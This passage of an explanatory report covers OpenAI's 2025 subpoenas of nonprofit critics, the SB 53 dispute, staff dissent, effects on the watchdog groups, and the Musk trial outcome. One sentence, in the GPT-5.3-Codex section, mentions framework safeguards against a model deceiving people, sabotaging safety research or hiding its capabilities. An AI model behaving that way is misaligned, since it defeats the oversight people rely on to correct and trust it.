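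Lehane argued that California should avoid duplicating other governments' rules, and that federal evaluators have security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. This makes sense for testing models, but SB 53's main duties were to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and a company could let a federal agency test its models without doing any of those things. His case for the European code was better, since he said it already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

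Kwon's statement was therefore formally true. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's previous bill outright a year earlier, in a letter with "OPPOSE" in its subject line (OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024)), but it took no such position on SB 53. Field's claim that OpenAI had "publicly fought" SB 53 is too strong. Calvin still had good grounds for saying that the company was trying to gut the bill, because Lehane's proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from most of it. OpenAI's stance had changed by August 2026, when it asked California for more regulation after cybersecurity incidents of its own (Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

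Calvin's charge does not depend on whether OpenAI opposed the bill or only wanted to amend it. In both cases, the company was lobbying the governor about state AI rules while demanding a sponsor's private correspondence with legislators, which would have been useful to it. The demand also covered Calvin's messages with former OpenAI employees about a bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that Kwon had not explained this part of the demand.

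### Intimidation, a fishing expedition or careless lawyers

Timothy Lee, a journalist, wrote that he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He called OpenAI's tactics "scorched-earth", which the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered "extremely hyperbolic". But Lee thought it plausible that OpenAI's leaders had hired lawyers who are aggressive in every case and had not supervised them closely, and he did not conclude that the leaders had set out to harass anyone.

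Overzealous lawyers could explain the August subpoenas, but they are a poor explanation for what came later. An outside law firm handled the service, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about "this sort of stuff". But O'Leary publicly defended the search for funders in September, and OpenAI served FLI on 2 October, after the *Standard* had reported on the subpoenas. Later that month, Kwon published the requests himself and defended them, though this does not prove that he had approved their wording in August. thezvi argued that he would have thought the episode much less serious if Kwon had blamed overzealous lawyers and apologised.

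In a fishing expedition, a lawyer demands a broad range of documents in the hope of finding something useful, without good reason to think it is there. Much of the evidence fits this description. OpenAI had treated the name of a company that owned a house as a possible link to Musk. It wanted complete lists of funders, and Kwon wrote in October that the company was "still" curious about whether Encode was working with its competitors. It also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, which had already denied any tie to Musk.

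Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, also called the subpoena a fishing expedition, but she thought OpenAI was trying to learn "what we're doing strategically" about the restructuring. The requests about OpenAI's governance and SB 53 fit her theory at least as well as they fit a search for Musk's involvement. If she was right, OpenAI was using the lawsuit to learn its opponents' plans, which would be an abuse of discovery even if the company never meant to frighten anyone.

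Intent to intimidate is harder to show because no internal message or witness has come to light that reveals OpenAI's motives. The best evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI asked for material on particular bills from the groups that had worked on them, while California was debating SB 53 and two attorneys general were reviewing the company's restructuring. Calvin also cited Lehane's history as a political operative with a reputation for intimidating opponents. That explains why critics were suspicious, but no public evidence connects Lehane to the subpoenas.

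The timing also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI was collecting evidence for its counterclaims that summer and had subpoenaed Meta in June. It served FLI three days after Newsom signed SB 53, when a subpoena could no longer affect the bill. OpenAI apparently never asked a court to enforce its demands on the nonprofits, which would make sense if it had sent them only to frighten its critics, but also if it had lost interest or doubted it would win.

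Page thought the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation. He called the first "the least bad option" but said both had the same result, "an effective tax on criticism", because lawyers are expensive.

### Dissent among current and former staff

The most notable criticism came from Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Sharing Calvin's thread on 10 October, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He stressed that the views were his own.

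Achiam accepted that OpenAI should take part in politics and that it had enemies. He wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and that the company had both an interest in AI regulation and the expertise to contribute to it, but he objected to its method. So much about Musk was already public that OpenAI could use that to fight him, and it had many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. He argued that a company with a duty to all of humanity could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

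Achiam compared the episode to what he considered OpenAI's most significant crisis, the nondisparagement affair of 2024. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company and had threatened the equity of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, made this public, and OpenAI changed course. Achiam called Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" and said he had been reassured by how quickly his colleagues corrected the mistake. He concluded that OpenAI had to earn trust and could lose all of it if the company "ever even *seem[ed]*" to have "the little guy in our crosshairs".

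Given that lesson, Achiam's objection did not depend on why OpenAI had sent the subpoenas. If appearing to target small critics was enough to destroy trust, a lawful and sincere search for funding from Musk could do as much damage as a plan to intimidate. He added that dangerous uses of power come from "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback", and offered his post as pushback.

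Johnston had made the same comparison more harshly, writing that OpenAI once tried to silence its own employees "with similar tactics" and had now moved on to charities. In 2024, however, OpenAI had power over former employees' shares, whereas in 2025 it could impose legal costs on people with no financial tie to it. OpenAI also backed down in 2024, but Kwon neither apologised for the subpoenas nor conceded that any request had gone too far.

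Achiam took no position on SB 53, calling his opinions about the bill "entirely orthogonal" to the thread and saying this was not the time to share them. He did say that whistleblower protections were important, and he commended Calvin for speaking up. He did not call the subpoenas unlawful, say who had approved them or ask OpenAI to withdraw them. His post is evidence that a senior employee thought the company had misused its power, but it contains no inside information about the company's motive.

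Adler, a former insider, said that OpenAI's employees "really ought to know" what was being done. Helen Toner, who left the board after the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Kwon maintained that staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation, and cited a message telling them they could sign a petition in support of SB 1047. Achiam was evidently unsure whether this freedom extended to the subpoenas. thezvi did not hold that against OpenAI, since most companies expect employees to keep such criticism internal.

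In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 under Achiam, and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam stayed at the company as its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. No public evidence links the reorganisation to his post about the subpoenas.

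## Effects on the critics and events through 2026

Page called the subpoenas "an effective tax on criticism", a description that can be tested without settling what OpenAI intended. The subpoenas could cost the recipients money without making them say any less, or deter other people while the recipients kept talking. Only lost speech would count as a chilling effect, which occurs when people give up lawful speech or advocacy because they fear the consequences. There is good evidence of costs to the recipients but much less evidence that anyone stopped speaking out, partly because people who do so rarely announce it.

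### Money, insurance and reputation

Encode spent little on the dispute because it found lawyers who would work for free. Calvin told Field that this saved the group thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of dollars. The Midas Project could less easily have afforded such a bill, since $20,000 in legal fees would have taken more than a quarter of its income, which was under $75,000.

Johnston found a lawyer, but when he tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoena, every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one citing worries about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, "and that's another way of constraining speech." A group that publishes accusations against rich companies needs this kind of cover, because even a weak lawsuit could cost it more than a year's income. Johnston could limit which documents he handed over, but that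 did not change the insurers' minds. The other insurers' reasons are not known, and a one-person watchdog might have struggled to get cover anyway.

The subpoenas also posed a risk to the Midas Project's confidential sources and to the more than 10,000 people who had signed its open letter. Johnston avoided handing over everything, but any former OpenAI employee thinking of contacting him that autumn could not have known how the dispute would end. There is no public account of a source backing out for this reason.

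Nonprofit leaders also feared that the subpoenas would hurt their credibility by making people suspect them of ties to Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Kwon encouraged that suspicion when he wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued OpenAI, which he said raised "transparency questions". Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have said so if OpenAI had asked. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, he added that the group had described Musk's management of xAI as so bad that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

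Kwon had the timing roughly right, since nineteen months before October 2025 was March 2024, just after Musk filed his first lawsuit. But OpenAI had briefly fired Altman a few months earlier and then begun to explore new corporate structures, and the Chronicle traces the wider nonprofit campaign to those events. People had plenty of reasons unrelated to Musk to start a watchdog group in early 2024.

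Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation had a different complaint, telling Field that the subpoenas were "a bit of a distraction technique" and that the public was now hearing about them instead of the charitable assets at stake. The timing supports her, since the story broke 18 days before OpenAI completed the restructuring. But the story also gave reporters a reason to explain the restructuring to readers who had not followed it, and her coalition had already petitioned the attorneys general in April. It is hard to say whether the critics lost or gained attention overall.

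### How the groups responded

The recipients' most useful step was talking to each other. Johnston learned from other nonprofits with the same problem that lawyers considered the requests "unreasonable" and that he did not have to produce every document. A subpoena looks like a court order to someone who has never received one, so a small group without advice might have handed over far more than the rules required. Encode's formal objection cost less than asking a judge to cancel the subpoena would have.

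Several groups also went public about the subpoenas, which brought them support from former OpenAI employees, a law professor and even Achiam, and made the demands embarrassing for the company to pursue. But the publicity may have made it harder for Johnston to insure the Midas Project. Landymore writes that brokers refused to cover the group because of news coverage of its part in the lawsuit, whereas Field describes an insurer that was concerned about the dispute itself.

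### Whether the recipients said less

Until Newsom signed SB 53, Calvin kept quiet about OpenAI's demand for Encode's correspondence about the bill. This hurt the debate, because legislators made their last major amendments while the public did not know about the demand. But Calvin's silence was tactical, as he did not want to distract from the bill. He had also spoken to the *San Francisco Standard* in September, and Encode remained a sponsor until the bill became law. His delay is therefore weak evidence that the subpoena frightened him.

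The recipients' later conduct is stronger evidence that the subpoenas did not stop them from criticizing OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, one of the recipients, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex the week before. The accusation could become the first test of the law. Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had violated SB 53's requirement that it follow its own framework.

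OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this one did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This is a fair point, because OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report released with the model. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

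Calvin joined in, writing that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Six months after OpenAI subpoenaed them, both men were publicly accusing it of failing to follow its own safety plan, in violation of a law that Encode had sponsored. Johnston also kept giving interviews about the subpoena, telling one interviewer that it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address and had turned up with questions.

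The San Francisco Foundation also kept criticising OpenAI. It belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that had more than 60 member organisations in January 2026. The coalition was planning to press OpenAI's nonprofit to spread its assets beyond OpenAI shares, in case AI companies lose value.

The subpoenas may still have affected the recipients' work. Johnston spent time on lawyers and insurers that he could have spent monitoring AI companies. The groups were also unusually hard to deter, since criticising powerful companies was a large part of what they did. Their persistence is therefore weak evidence of how a cautious charity would act when deciding whether to sign its first open letter about OpenAI.

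### Whether others held back

Grimmelmann expected the requests to be "chilling" because they would give so much information to such a powerful company. The Chronicle, which has the best reporting on how the requests affected other organisations, found that nonprofit leaders considered them unusual and unsettling. Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the California Endowment, called them "distressing" and worried about the signal they sent to other nonprofits. His concern carries some weight because he had served on a commission that OpenAI set up to advise it on its charitable work and was not one of the company's usual opponents.

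Despite this unease, nobody in the Chronicle's article describes dropping a campaign or refusing to sign a letter because of the subpoenas. The Tech Oversight Project, which had published The OpenAI Files with the Midas Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena by late October 2025 and might have had good reason to keep quiet. Instead, its director, Sacha Haworth, told Field that OpenAI was engaged in "lawfare" and making "paranoid accusations" about advocacy groups.

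A chilling effect would be hard to find even if it were large. Reporters interview people who are willing to talk, and a charity that decides to avoid OpenAI has no reason to announce it. Admitting that it was afraid to criticise the company would itself be a criticism. The count of seven subpoenaed nonprofits includes only groups that disclosed their subpoenas, so it would omit any recipient frightened into silence.

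Any critics who kept quiet because of the subpoenas would be harder to identify than the former OpenAI employees who kept quiet because of nondisparagement agreements. Until Daniel Kokotajlo made those agreements public in 2024, an outsider could not tell whether a former employee was protecting his shares or simply had no complaint. But the agreements were at least in writing, while someone who decides not to speak after reading about another group's subpoena leaves no document.

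OpenAI's grants make it harder still to tell whether the subpoenas silenced critics. Its nonprofit announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in December 2025, and the Chronicle notes that nonprofits always take a risk when they criticise a possible funder. A charity that said nothing about OpenAI in 2026 may have feared a subpoena, but it may also have wanted a grant or had other priorities. At least one grantee, the faith and community network PICO California, accepted $450,000 but said it would stay in Eyes on OpenAI and keep pressing the nonprofit to give more. Its director said the grant came with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities.

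The number of groups in the campaign is a crude check on whether others withdrew. More than 50 organisations signed the San Francisco Foundation's petition in April 2025, and Eyes on OpenAI had more than 60 members nine months later. If the subpoenas scared groups away from the campaign, others had replaced them. These figures don't cover individual researchers, donors or former OpenAI employees, who had more to lose from disclosure than a coalition member whose name was already public.

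### The completed restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI complete the restructuring in October 2025 with conditions on oversight, while acknowledging concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal authority over the new public benefit corporation and held 26 per cent of its shares. That stake accounts for most of the foundation's roughly $130 billion in assets, which make it the largest nonprofit in the United States.

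The critics got part of what they wanted. Not for Private Gain had argued above all that the nonprofit must keep control, and formally it did. The San Francisco Foundation's coalition did not get the independent charities it had asked for. Bell told the Chronicle that the foundation and the company are "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles." They share all but one of their board members.

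Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the arrangement by saying that the foundation's stake grows in value as the company succeeds, which leaves more money for charity. His defence addresses concern about the size of the charitable fund, but not Bell's concern about who controls it. The foundation is also legally a public charity, so it does not have to pay out 5 per cent of its assets each year, as most large foundations must.

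### The April letter and the verdict

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before jury selection in Musk's case, OpenAI went back to the same two attorneys general. Kwon asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk in his efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's counterclaims had cited Musk's letters to those officials as part of a campaign of harassment. OpenAI could reply that Musk had done much more than write letters. But its own request makes it harder to treat lobbying the attorneys general as suspicious in itself, and such lobbying was a large part of the nonprofits' campaign.

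The trial lasted three weeks. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on 18 May a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

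The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a question also central to the San Francisco Foundation's petition. OpenAI therefore defeated Musk without a ruling that its critics were wrong about the restructuring.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested the appeal would struggle, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. His lawyers were preparing the appeal a week later (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). No ruling on the appeal is known.

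The jury's verdict did not cover Musk's antitrust claims, which the judge had put on hold indefinitely in April 2025 (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). In July 2026 she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate them. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) quotes an order that also covers any "counterclaims" the parties have filed or may file. That wording seems broad enough to include OpenAI's counterclaims over the takeover bid, if they are still pending, but no outcome is known. Those counterclaims were OpenAI's main legal ground for questioning the nonprofits. If the two sides settle, a court may never decide whether Musk ran the campaign that OpenAI alleged or whether any nonprofit took part.

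The bid came up at the trial on 30 April, when Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during OpenAI's cross-examination of him and accidentally opened the way to wide-ranging evidence about the offer (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*). No known evidence from the trial shows that Musk funded or directed the work of any subpoenaed group, beyond his 2015 donation to FLI, which was already public. This does not rule out a hidden link, because the trial was about Musk's claims rather than OpenAI's counterclaims, and Encode had refused most of OpenAI's requests. But OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk under oath, and the company had an obvious reason to publicise any link it found.
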